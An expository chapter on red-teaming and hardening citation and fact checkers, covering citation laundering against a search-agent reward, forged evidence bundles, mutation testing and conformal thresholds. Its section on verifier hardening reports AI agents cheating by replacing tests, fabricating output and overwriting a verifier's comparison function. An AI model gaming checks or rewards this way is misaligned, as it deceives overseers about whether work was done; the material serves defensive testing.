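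To find such omissions, a checker has to start from the question and the sources, list the facts a good answer needs, and look for each one in the answer. Making that list requires judging which facts are important, the same judgement that made omissions hard to confirm in the medical notes. Before testing, a developer should therefore write down what an answer must contain, such as any restriction or warning that applies to the user's plan.

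## Red-team reports: how gaps are found, repaired and tested again

Unlike an audit, red-teaming is a deliberate search for text that defeats a checker, so that its developer can repair it.

FEVER 2.0, a 2019 contest, divided this work into three roles. Builders entered systems that verified claims against Wikipedia, breakers wrote claims meant to defeat those systems, and fixers made repairs. In their survey of attacks on fact-checkers, Liu and colleagues describe the contest results for Fact Mixing, an attack that used the language model GPT-2 to blend facts from several sources into one claim. Systems could label these claims correctly without finding any of the right evidence. The FEVER score credits a verdict only when the evidence is also right, so they then scored zero, a failure that verdict accuracy alone would not have shown.

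### The procedure, applied to one gap

Suppose a checker splits the bridge answer at full stops and asks a judge whether the cited page supports each sentence. The judge tends to accept a two-part sentence when the page confirms one part, so the semicolon merge described earlier gets the repairs claim through. A developer could find and close the gap in eight steps:

1. Write down the rule. Here, every factual clause needs a source that supports it.
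2. State what the attacker may see and change. This attacker has read the splitter's code and may change punctuation and joining words, but not the sources.
3. Generate candidates. The attacker joins the repairs claim to the span sentence with a semicolon, a dash, a pair of brackets and the word "and".
4. Confirm by hand that each candidate breaks the rule. "Its main span is 214 metres long; the register lists no closures" looks similar, but the register may well support it. Automatic validity tests such as AtomEval's can remove some bad candidates first.
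5. Find the stage at fault. Given the repairs clause alone, with the register page, the judge rejects it. The splitter is therefore the stage to repair.
6. Make the repair. The splitter now cuts between clauses, and the judge checks each clause against the citation that follows it.
7. Keep the case as a regression test, which runs again whenever the checker changes. The test should record the reason for the rejection as well as the rejection itself.
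8. Retest with attacks that played no part in the repair, and with legitimate text.

For the last step, a new attack might put the claim in a relative clause: "The bridge, which has never closed for repairs, has a main span of 214 metres." A legitimate sentence might be: "Its main span is 214 metres long; each side span is 60 metres", with one citation that supports both halves. A cruder repair that required a separate citation for every clause would stop the original attack but also reject this legitimate sentence.

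### Citation laundering

Developers can red-team a training reward in the same way before training anything on it. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) did this in *HERALD* for search agents, models that search a collection of passages and answer questions with citations. The reward they audited is a weighted sum of seven measures.

| Measure | Weight |
|---|---|
| Quality of the answer | +1.15 |
| How well the evidence supports it | +1.05 |
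| Whether the output has the required form | +0.30 |
| Invalid actions | −0.80 |
| Share of seven warning flags that the answer sets off | −0.55 |
| Cost of searching | −0.04 |
| Length | −0.004 |

The audit takes a logged answer, makes one change that breaks a rule, and scores both versions. The attack succeeds if the changed version scores at least as high as the original. The logs came from Qwen3-8B and covered 600 questions, most of which require facts from several passages. For 593 of the questions, all three edits below were possible without triggering a detector meant for a different violation.

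| Edit | What stays the same | Success against the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Delete every search | Answer and citations | 0% |
| Replace a citation with an invented identifier | Answer and searches | 0% |
| Replace a citation with a real passage the agent never retrieved | Answer and searches | 4.30% to 6.66% |

Two of the three edits, which a developer might have expected to be loopholes, succeeded on none of the 593 questions, though the true success rate for each could still be as high as 0.50% at 95% confidence. Deleting the searches avoids the deduction for making them, but it sets off two of the seven flags, which lower the reward by about 0.16, more than the edit gains. A simpler reward that scored only the answer did not penalise any of the three edits.

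The third edit is citation laundering. The attacker ranks passages by the words they share with the question and answer, then produces up to eight candidates. Its first choice succeeded in 4.30% of cases. The 6.66% figure comes from choosing the highest-scoring of the same candidates, which requires the correct answers and the dataset's lists of supporting passages. A real attacker would not have these, so 6.66% is an upper limit for these candidates rather than the success rate of a stronger attacker.

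Laundering sets off one flag, which deducts only $0.55/7 \approx 0.08$. The edit can gain more than that if the dataset happens to list the new passage as support. Liu and colleagues closed the gap by deducting a further 1.2 whenever an answer cites a real passage that the agent did not retrieve. No laundering attempt then succeeded. They also tried every combination of this penalty and similar ones for the other two edits, and only the combinations that included this penalty worked. When they halved it, 3.2% of attacks still succeeded.

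The repair also held on 3,829 logged answers from four models. The best laundering candidate had succeeded against the original reward in 10.6% to 19.6% of cases, depending on the model.

### Why a larger repair did worse

The researchers also tested a reward with more penalties. It lowered the scores of laundered answers by an average of 2.13 points, compared with 1.69 for the single penalty, but the best candidate still succeeded in 3.37% of cases.

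One of the added penalties deducts 0.8 from an answer that cites a passage the dataset does not list as support. In one logged case, the larger reward had deducted 0.8 from the original answer for citing such a passage. Laundering replaced the citation with one to a different passage, which removed the deduction.

| Reward | Change in score from laundering |
|---|---|
| Original reward | +0.814 |
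| With the 1.2 penalty for unretrieved passages | −0.386 |
| With the larger set of penalties | +0.414 |

In general, if $M_0$ is the attack's gain under the original reward, its gain with a set of penalties $S$ is

$$M_S = M_0 - \sum_{j \in S} \lambda_j\,\bigl[f_j(\text{edited}) - f_j(\text{original})\bigr],$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the size of penalty $j$, and $f_j$ is 1 if the penalty applies and 0 if not. When the original incurs a penalty and the edited version avoids it, the bracket is −1 and the attack gains. Among answers that already incurred the 0.8 penalty, the best candidate succeeded 13.92% of the time. Among the rest it succeeded 0.22% of the time. The average hid this because heavy losses on most answers outweighed the gains on a few.

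The larger reward also penalised about a quarter of the answers that followed the audit's basic rules, mainly because it treated the dataset's lists of supporting passages as complete. A checker that decides whether to release an answer can avoid the trade-off between penalties by rejecting any citation to a page that wasn't retrieved, regardless of the rest of the score.

To test the repair in training, Liu and colleagues trained two copies of one model, one with the original reward and one with the 1.2 penalty. The second copy's citation precision was 2.02 percentage points higher, and its share of unsupported citations was 1.69 points lower. It is doubtful that the penalty caused these differences, because it applied to only 18 of 58,368 training answers and changed the comparison between answers in only five of about 7,300 groups. Each reward also had only one training run.

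The penalty also did not make laundering rarer. In 3,840 test answers from each copy, the one trained on the original reward laundered no citations, and the one trained with the penalty laundered them in seven answers. The audit had found a weakness in the reward, but these models hardly ever exploited it.

HERALD concerns citations for factual answers, but its repair settles only whether the system retrieved the source, not whether the source supports the claim.

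### Refusals that no test covers

Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, describes a program that verifies test results packaged in an "evidence bundle", which contains data files, a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, headline numbers, and instructions for recomputing them from the data. A citation checker could fail in the same ways as this program, although the program doesn't judge whether a page supports a sentence.

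An outside engineer, Giulio D'Erme, audited the program and built a bundle that reported 9,999 verdicts when the data contained three. He replaced one data file with an empty value and updated the file's fingerprint to match. The program recomputed the numbers from the empty value, found no mismatch and passed the bundle. Hill accepted D'Erme's fix, then found four more forgeries that passed.

| Change to the bundle | Why it passed | Repair |
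|---|---|---|
| Store the headline numbers as text | The program compared only values stored as numbers | Compare numbers stored as text too |
| Delete the instruction to recompute a number | No rule required a check for every data file | Reject any data file that no check reads |
| Capitalise the severity labels of failed tests | Unrecognised labels counted as zero severity | Reject unrecognised labels |
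| Delete identifying stamps from the data | The program compared stamps only where it found them | Reject data with missing stamps |

The third change gave a vulnerability score of zero to a bundle whose data recorded three failed tests. The honest score was 0.45.

Hill calls this kind of fault a vacuous pass, in which a program reports success without making the comparison it was supposed to make. A citation checker would have the same fault if it skipped every page that failed to load, then passed the answer because it found no unsupported citations.

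Hill used mutation testing to see how many of the program's refusals had working tests. A refusal is a line of code that rejects a bundle for a particular reason. Mutation testing involves making a small change to a program, in this case disabling one refusal, and then running the tests to see whether any fail. If they all pass, the tests cannot detect a failure of that refusal.

| Version of the program | Refusals whose removal a test detected | Share |
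|---|---|---|
| Before Hill's four repairs | 37 of 112 | 33.0% |
| After the repairs | 39 of 119 | 32.8% |
| After adding tests for untested refusals | 112 of 119 | 94.1% |
| A later version, with more refusals and tests | 143 of 143 | 100% |

The four repairs stopped the known forgeries, but the tests still covered only 37 of the original 112 refusals. The repairs also added seven new refusals, of which the tests covered two. The large rise in coverage came from 75 tests, each written for a refusal that had none. Some of that rise follows from the design, because the score counts covered refusals and each test was written to cover one.

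The project already had 16 forged bundles to show that the program could reject bad input. On their own, they detected the removal of only 10 of the original 112 refusals. Each bundle could detect the removal of at most one, so even a perfect set of 16 would have left 96 refusals untested.

A developer could apply the same method, which needs only a checker's code and tests, to the bridge checker. That checker might reject an answer because a citation is missing, a page fails to load, or a page does not support the claim. If no test fails when the developer disables the check for pages that fail to load, the tests probably include no broken links. Apart from D'Erme's audit, Hill's evidence comes from one program that he wrote and measured himself, so the percentages are weak evidence about other checkers.

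### Tests that test nothing

Mutation testing can itself produce a vacuous pass. After his four repairs, Hill ran the measurement and got a score of 119 out of 119. But two tests were failing before he disabled anything. His script counted a refusal as covered if any test failed while that refusal was disabled, so those two failures made every refusal count as covered. The script now stops unless all the tests pass on the unaltered program.

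A related fault is rejecting a bundle for the wrong reason. On computers with a common Windows setting, copying the project changed the line endings in its files, so their fingerprints no longer matched. The program still rejected all 20 forged bundles in the later test set, but for 14 of them it no longer gave the reason the bundle was meant to test. It also rejected an honest bundle. A script that looked only for rejections would have missed both problems and reported complete success.

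Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, tested for vacuous passes. In that project, AI agents wrote programs that check mathematical proofs, such as a proof that no input to a piece of software can violate a rule. Philipp's team of agents then planted defects to see which ones the project's safeguards would accept. The safeguards rejected all five false proofs but accepted all seven vacuous tests, which could not have caught anything.

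After the repair, none of the seven passed. This is limited evidence, because the retest used the same seven tests the repair was written for. Autonomous attackers might have produced new variants, but the earlier attempt to use them had stopped when the models' safety guardrails blocked or halted the work. The proof checkers also have an advantage over a support judge, because a formal proof either follows exact rules or doesn't, while whether a web page supports a sentence is often a matter of judgement. A test for support can still be vacuous in the same way.

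A simple defence for a citation checker is to pair every test with one that should have the opposite result. If the checker rejects the repairs claim when it cites the archive page, it should accept the same claim when it cites an invented page that states it. A checker that never reads the page will fail one of the two tests.

### Attacks on separate safeguards

The pairing also exposes a checker that rejects everything. *BeTaL-GBI* (Spivey and Huang, 2026) started from an experiment in which a small language model produced 768 proposed actions in the wrong format. The gate, a program that decides which proposals may proceed, rejected them all. It let nothing harmful through, but the result could not show whether it would recognise a harmful proposal in the right format.

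They then built 512 artificial cases, most modelled on changes to health records, and wrote two scripted adversaries. The first, the "confident hallucinator", cited the correct evidence, claimed high confidence, and always asked the gate to admit the record. In 221 cases the record did not justify admission. The gate admitted 98 records, none of them wrongly. The second adversary, the "evidence forger", always proposed the right action but cited evidence that did not exist. The gate rejected all 512 of its proposals.

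The two scripts test different safeguards. Checking only whether the evidence existed would have missed the first adversary's excessive requests, and checking only the action would have missed the second's false references. In the bridge answer, the first case corresponds to the repairs claim cited to a real page that does not support it, and the second to the correct opening date cited to an invented page.

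Spivey and Huang also removed some of the gate's 16 rules to confirm that their tests depended on those rules. With two rules removed, the gate accepted a record it should have refused. Removing rules is the same idea as disabling refusals in Hill's program.

The number of false rejections depends on which records count as legitimate. The gate rejected none of the 99 records deliberately left clean, but it rejected five of a wider set of 117, or 4.3%, just above the 4% target. A developer who chose between these sets after seeing the results could report either a pass or a failure.

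The tests with the 512 cases used no language model, and the gate checked structured fields, not prose. The results support testing safeguards separately, but they don't show how well any gate would handle a sentence written by a model.

### Attack, repair and attack again

A repair can open a new gap or leave a related one unfixed, so red-teaming usually takes several rounds. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) automated the whole cycle of finding, repairing and retesting gaps. Their verifiers are programs that decide whether an AI agent has completed a computing task, such as fixing a bug, rather than whether a factual claim is true. An agent may cheat by replacing the tests or fabricating the expected output.

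The method first moves the verifier to a separate workspace that the agent can't alter. One copy of a fairly weak model then reads the verifier's code and tries to cheat, and another repairs whatever weakness the first one exploited. The program accepts a repair only if it passes three checks:

- A reviewer model confirms that the repair has not weakened the task's requirements.
- Known legitimate solutions still pass.
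- A model that has not seen those solutions can still solve the task honestly.

The third check caught a fault that the second missed. One repaired verifier accepted all 11 stored solutions to a task but rejected a new, legitimate one because it used a file that the verifier no longer collected. A citation checker could fail in the same way if its developer always tested it on the same few honest answers.

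Zeng and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Luna to harden verifiers for 102 tasks, then tested the verifiers with stronger models. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 as shares of its attempts. The last column gives its success rate when it tried to do the tasks honestly.

| Verifier | Cheating, no hints | Cheating, known exploits | Cheating, with verifier's code | Honest attempts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
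| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Separate workspace only | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| One repair, based on up to 15 successful attacks | 24.5% | 15.4% | 83.3% | 93.8% |
| Up to 15 rounds of attack and repair | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| The same, without the three checks | 7.5% | 4.9% | 57.5% | 71.2% |

Repeated rounds of attack and repair worked better than one repair based on a batch of attacks. In one task, the attacker disabled a comparison function that the verifier relied on. The repair added a new function, but the next attack overwrote it, so the second repair put the comparison directly into the verifier. An attacker who stopped after the first success would have missed the second weakness.

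The last row shows the drawback of judging a repair only by the attacks it stops. Without the three checks, cheating fell slightly further, but honest success fell by 20 percentage points.

Hardening also worked better when the weak model could read the verifier's code. When Zeng and colleagues withheld the code from the weak model, Opus 5, which could read it, later succeeded in 91.2% of its attempts, compared with 63.1% after the full procedure. A developer who red-teams a citation checker should give the attacker the splitter's rules and the judge's instructions, even if real users never see them.

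### What a failed attack shows

A failed attack shows only that this attacker, with this knowledge and this number of attempts, did not find a way through. An attacker with the code still succeeded in most attempts against the hardened verifiers. Known exploits succeeded in only 5.2% of attempts, so the verifiers would look almost secure to someone who tried nothing else.

The number of candidates also matters. The HERALD researchers varied it in a second laundering attack, which ranked passages with BM25, a standard keyword search method. The table gives the success rate against the original reward when they chose the highest-scoring candidate.

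| Candidates | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.38% |
| 2 | 6.41% |
| 4 | 9.78% |
| 8 | 12.48% |
| 16 | 13.74% |

A red team that tried one passage per question would have reported less than a third of the rate found with sixteen. None of these candidates succeeded against the repaired reward. But Liu and colleagues did not try passages ranked by meaning or attacks written by a language model, so their bound of 0.50% applies only to the kinds of attack they ran.

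People who did not build the checker can find gaps that its builders' tests miss. In Philipp's project, independent reviewers examined the rules behind one proof-checking step six times. Four of those reviews found faults, although the project's validation program had reported full success every time.

D'Erme also returned to Hill's program after it had reached 143 out of 143. He replaced a data file with a link to an identical file outside the bundle, and the program passed it, even though the bundle was supposed to contain all its evidence. No refusal covered this case, so mutation testing had nothing to disable. To find a missing refusal, a developer has to take each thing the written rule forbids and look for the line of the checker that would reject it.

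## What a checker can guarantee, and at what cost

Red-teaming can't show that a checker has no gaps left, so a developer has to decide what the checker can still guarantee. A program can guarantee that a quotation appears word for word in its source, but not that the source supports the sentence around it. A statistical method can guarantee that a chosen share of unsupported claims will be caught, but only under conditions that an attacker can break. Each guarantee also has a drawback, usually that the checker blocks or removes some correct text.

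### Fixed rules and model judges

A fixed rule gives the same result every time it runs on the same text, and when it fails, a developer can find the line responsible. Language models offer neither advantage. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, ran a fact-checker twice with settings meant to make it repeatable. The model judging the claims received identical requests both times but changed its verdict on 20 of 293 claims. Rewording the prompt can also change the results. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for programs that verify references, it raised the share of references that a Claude Sonnet verifier called uncertain from 2.0% to 8.7%.

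Models can also do badly on questions that a database can often settle. When *GhostCite* had 13 models judge whether references were valid, their average accuracy was 38%, worse than guessing. A rule-based lookup tool in *HALLMARK* wrongly flagged only 5.1% of valid references. It caught 82.0% of the faulty ones, or 99.2% excluding the 12% to 14% of entries that had no database record. The tool and the benchmark were designed together, which may have inflated the tool's scores.

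Fixed rules catch only the faults they cover, and missing records are a typical weakness. Even deciding whether a source exists can require judgement. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* counts a real work cited with the wrong year as real, but counts a real title with another work's authors as fabricated, because the citation describes a work that does not exist.

Checkers need model judges because whether a passage supports a claim depends on its meaning. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared scientific claims with passages that supported or contradicted them. The overlap in vocabulary was almost the same for both (0.064 and 0.055 on a scale from 0 to 1), so a rule that matches words could not tell them apart. AttrScore, a small model trained to judge attribution, separated the two groups, giving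 supporting passages an average support score of 0.83 and contradicting ones 0.50, though 0.50 is high for a contradiction.

A judge also has to check whether the references support a claim, not just whether they contradict it. In one test in *JuryProbe* (2026), a panel of judges with reference texts accepted all 300 clean claims and 42 of 300 corrupted ones. The corruptions added statements that the references did not mention, so a consistency check passed many of them. The same check would accept the repairs sentence, because no source contradicts it.

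A sensible design uses rules to check whether a source exists, whether the system retrieved it and whether a quotation matches, and uses a model only to judge whether the passage supports the claim. Writers can reduce the model's work. The online post *Designing AI factual claims for “easy verification”* proposes building answers around exact quotations from primary sources, each with enough context to interpret it, a named author and a quick way to open the full document. A simple model or program then checks that the quotations are copied correctly. In the bridge answer, the writer could quote the register for the span but would have nothing to quote about repairs.

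A commenter objected that this works only when a source already states the fact in a form the reader can use. The post's author agreed that most requests call for explanation or synthesis, and suggested labelling inferences and checking the finished explanation against its sources. That check again requires a support judge. The proposal is untested, so it is unclear how many readers would open the sources.

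### Showing only what passes

Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, tests how far fixed rules can go when the evidence is structured data. A program chooses the best credit cards for a household, and a language model explains the choice. The model writes each claim with a list of the evidence, names and numbers it relies on. Four checks then run without a language model:

1. The cited piece of evidence exists.
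2. Every listed name is on the allowed list.
3. Every listed number exactly matches an allowed one.
4. The evidence is of the type that this kind of claim requires. For example, a comparison must cite a record of which card won the category.

The system can give the model one chance to repair failed claims. The user then sees only the claims that pass all four checks. The table gives the results for 150 explanations from each model.

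| Model | Claims that passed, without → with repair | Passing claims per explanation, without → with repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 19.7% → 28.0% | 1.60 → 1.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.1% → 41.3% | 4.29 → 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% → 54.3% | 7.15 → 6.67 |

For Llama and Claude, repair left the user with fewer verified claims, even though the pass rate rose slightly. After repair, 24.7% of GPT-4o mini's explanations had no claims left, compared with 1.3% of Claude's.

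A rejected claim could still be true. Nearly all the claims that still failed after repair broke the fourth rule, which concerns the type of evidence. The number check also rejected "2400.0" when the allowed form was "2400.00". Three people reviewed 25 claims against the first three rules, and their majority verdict matched the program's on only half of the claims where the two could be compared.

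The program can also pass claims it should reject, because it checks the model's lists and not its sentences. Its guarantee therefore doesn't cover the text the user reads. One claim passed with empty lists even though it contained a phrase that all three reviewers rejected. As with ScientistOne's tags, the writing model controls what gets checked. Gupta did not test deliberate attacks, but acknowledges that a model that knows the allowed values could write misleading claims that pass.

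### Withdrawing a verdict

Rules can also check a model judge's work. In the fact-checker that Pavlíček and colleagues studied, the judge labels a claim "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" or "not enough information", and rates each passage separately. If the verdict breaks a validation rule, the program replaces it with "not enough information". This happened for 24 of the 293 claims, as shown in the table.

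| Rule | Correct verdicts lost | Wrong verdicts withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| At least one passage must point the same way as the verdict, with a confidence of 0.6 or more | 3 | 6 |
| For a reported statement, the evidence must establish who said what, and when | 7 | 3 |
| "Conflicting evidence" requires passages on both sides, and passages on both sides require that verdict | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 10 | 14 |

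A fourth rule, that the evidence must cover the whole of a supported claim, was never triggered. "Not enough information" was the right label for only five of the 14 claims whose verdicts were withdrawn, so the rules lowered accuracy as it is usually measured. On AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims, correct verdicts fell from 71 to 65 out of 100.

But accuracy understates the rules' value against evasion. In five of the other nine cases, the judge's reasoning led to "refuted", but its verdict field contained "supported". The rules stopped these five false acceptances, but this did not raise the accuracy score. A better repair would recompute the verdict from the judge's ratings of the passages, which would have given the right label in all five.

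The rule on reported statements, which looks for words such as "declared", caused most of the damage. It withdrew a correct refutation of a claim that the first coronavirus case in a county "had been declared" by a certain date. It also treated "states" as a verb in a claim about revenue going to Nigerian states. Confirming that a claim reports someone's words before applying the rule would avoid these errors.

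The number of correct verdicts lost also depends on which model acts as the judge. When ten models judged the same evidence without the rule on reported statements, the net effect ranged from four correct verdicts gained to 15 lost. A developer who changes the judge should therefore measure the effect of the rules again. The claims were also used during the system's development, so the exact counts may not hold for new claims.

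### Judges disagree about what to flag

A developer can't promise a low rate of unsupported citations until someone has measured it, and the result depends heavily on the judge. When Goo and colleagues had five judges score the same cited answers from research assistants, the share of citations rated unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. The next table shows how the judges performed on 208 scientific claims with human labels.

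| Judge | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's own judge | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

The strict judges miss few unsupported claims but reject most supported ones, so their high estimates include many false rejections. These error rates don't transfer directly to the research assistants' answers. If DeBERTa-NLI rejected 75% of supported claims there too, it would flag at least 75% of all citations, but it flags only 18%, so the labelled claims must be harder to judge.

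Three of the judges also scored 300 of the cited sentences. Agreement was 0.90 to 0.96 on which citations were supported but only 0.27 to 0.30 on which were not. Some of this follows from how often each judge flags anything. If one judge flags 3 citations in 100 and another flags 18, agreement on the flagged ones can't exceed

$$\frac{2 \times 3}{3 + 18} \approx 0.29,$$

even if the second judge flags all three that the first does. Low agreement can therefore mean that the judges draw the line in different places, not that they rank the citations differently.

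On the labelled claims, the three judges distinguished supported from unsupported ones about equally well, with AUC-ROC values of 0.87 to 0.90. A developer can therefore choose a cheap judge and concentrate on setting its threshold.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Conformal calibration sets that threshold using cases with known answers. Goo and colleagues apply it to a judge's support scores, and it works even if the judge is mediocre. For example, a developer might have 99 citations that people have labelled as unsupported, and be willing to miss 10% of such citations.

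The developer sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest, takes the 90th as the threshold, and flags every citation that scores at or below it. In general, with $n$ labelled cases and a tolerance of $\alpha$, the threshold is the score in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here $k = 100 \times 0.9 = 90$.

If a new unsupported citation comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of falling in the first 90 and being flagged. Tied scores can only raise that chance. If the 90th score is 0.40 and the repairs sentence scores 0.15 against the archive page, the checker flags it.

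The guarantee has limits even when its assumption holds. The 90% is an average over possible sets of 99 labelled cases, and for any one set the true catch rate will usually lie between roughly 83% and 95%. The guarantee also applies to each citation separately, so an answer with five unsupported citations has only a $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$ chance of having all five flagged, if the errors are independent. It does not limit how many supported citations the checker flags by mistake.

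In a test on questions about research papers, the method caught 90% of unsupported citations with a target of 90%, and 98% with a target of 98%. At the 90% target, it flagged 3.3% of citations from the research assistant OpenScholar and 6.1% from another, PaperQA2. That leaves few citations for a person to review, but the threshold for flagging them came from unusually easy cases.

### When new claims differ from the old ones

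The unsupported citations in that calibration set pointed to other passages in the same paper, and the judge gave them a low average score of 0.20. Real mistakes are often harder to spot, because the cited passage is on the right topic but doesn't establish the claim. Unsupported claims that people had labelled scored 0.50 on average, and the threshold designed to catch 90% caught only 37% of them. A 98% target raised the share caught to 61%.

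Recalibrating on the harder cases restores the guarantee, but the checker then flags more citations. An attacker can break the guarantee again by choosing text that scores high. Anyone who can see the scores can reword the repairs claim until it scores above 0.40, and an attacker who can't see them can still keep trying new wordings. Calibrating on known attacks protects only against similar ones. Goo and colleagues leave for future work how to defend against text optimised to fool the judge.

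A related method, conformal factuality, removes low-scoring claims from an answer so that, with a chosen probability, every remaining claim is true. It assumes that the claims used for calibration resemble those it will check. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) broke this assumption by calibrating the method on claims written by GPT-4 and applying it to claims from smaller models. The share of answers with only true claims could fall below the target, most sharply in mathematics. Some scoring methods still met the target with one model, but they removed many more true claims and did not meet it consistently with other models.

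In a harder test, the researchers replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones. They kept a false claim only if a language model judged that it could have made the mistake itself. Factuality fell sharply as the share of false claims rose. With 25% false claims in the test, adding too few false claims to the calibration set left factuality below the target. Adding enough restored the guarantee but left many more answers empty. If a judge gives convincing false claims the same scores as true ones, a threshold can't remove the false claims without also removing the true ones.

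Empty answers can hide this loss because they contain no false claims and so count as factual. Suppose 40% of answers are empty and 85% of the rest contain only true claims. The reported factuality rate would be $0.40 + 0.60 \times 0.85 = 91\%$, which meets a 90% target. Chen and colleagues therefore also report the share of non-empty answers, the factuality of those answers alone, and whether the remaining text still answers the question.

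Calibration can fail even when the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models while varying the randomness of their word choice and their numerical precision. Changing these settings alone could shift the scores enough to make the original calibration overstate reliability. A developer should recalibrate after changing them, even if the model stays the same.

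### What blocking costs

Requiring every claim to pass can block many long answers that are fully correct. If a checker has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each true claim, it blocks $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$ of fully correct answers with 20 claims. The next table shows how low the error rate has to be.

| True claims wrongly rejected | Fully correct 20-claim answers blocked |
|---|---|
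| 9% | 85% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 1% | 18% |
| 0.26% | 5% |

A checker's errors probably cluster in difficult answers, which would reduce the number of answers it blocks. In the extreme case, a checker with a 5% error rate could reject every claim in 5% of answers and none elsewhere, so it would block only 5% of answers. A developer should measure how many fully correct answers pass, because the error rate for single claims doesn't determine that number.

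Loosening the standard recovers some of the lost text. *FactReview* (2026) describes a system that checks the claims in scientific papers and leaves a claim unverified when the evidence is too weak. Its default setting had a coverage of 77.6% and a false support rate of 6.8%. The lenient setting raised coverage to 84.7% and false support to 10.4%.

A checker that acts on single claims instead of whole answers discards less content. *AtomCite* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks page citations in scanned documents by reading both the page image and its extracted text. The system's main rule is that it must never silently delete uncertain content or give that content false authority.

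| What the system finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| The cited page supports the claim | Keeps it |
| A page within two pages of it supports the claim | Corrects the page number |
| None of these pages supports the claim | Removes it |
| The image and the text give opposite results | Keeps it and adds a flag |

In a test with deliberately faulty citations, 34.3% were correct before correction and 87.0% to 89.9% were correct afterward, depending on the underlying model. About 92% of the correct claims were kept. The judge wrongly rejected between 9% and 10% of supported claims, so a rule requiring all 20 claims to pass would be unusable.

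The system doesn't always follow its own rule. When a true claim had the wrong page number, the right page was within two pages only 69.3% of the time. If the right page is farther away, the system deletes the claim without searching the rest of the document. Widening the search made page corrections less accurate, so flagging these claims would be safer than deleting them. Corrections are also risky, because the system chose the right new page only 50.8% to 58.7% of the time on errors that models had made naturally, and a false claim with a plausible new citation may look more trustworthy than before.

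Deletion can also create a harmful omission, for example if the judge wrongly rejects the warning that the Ostrey Bridge is closed to lorries. The checker should at least mark the deletion for the reader and recheck the shortened answer against the question.

Flagging keeps the text, but someone has to review the flags. *FACTWASH* (2026) describes a checker for AI rewrites that turn hearsay into fact. About one in four of the checker's flags is a false alarm, so the paper recommends that flagged claims be reviewed by default, not blocked. The checker keeps claims it can't check and logs them as unverified.

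Disagreement between judges can help reviewers decide which claims to check first. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts examined 100 claims that a checker had accepted and found five errors, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline gives 170. Claims that a second judge had disputed were wrong 27.3% of the time, compared with 2.2% for a random group. The higher rate is imprecise because it appears to come from three errors in only 11 claims.

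Weighting the groups by size gave an estimated error rate of 3.2% for all accepted claims. If the two groups together represent every accepted claim, about 4% were disputed, and those contained about a third of the errors. Reviewing only the disputed claims would be efficient, but it would leave the rest of the errors in place.
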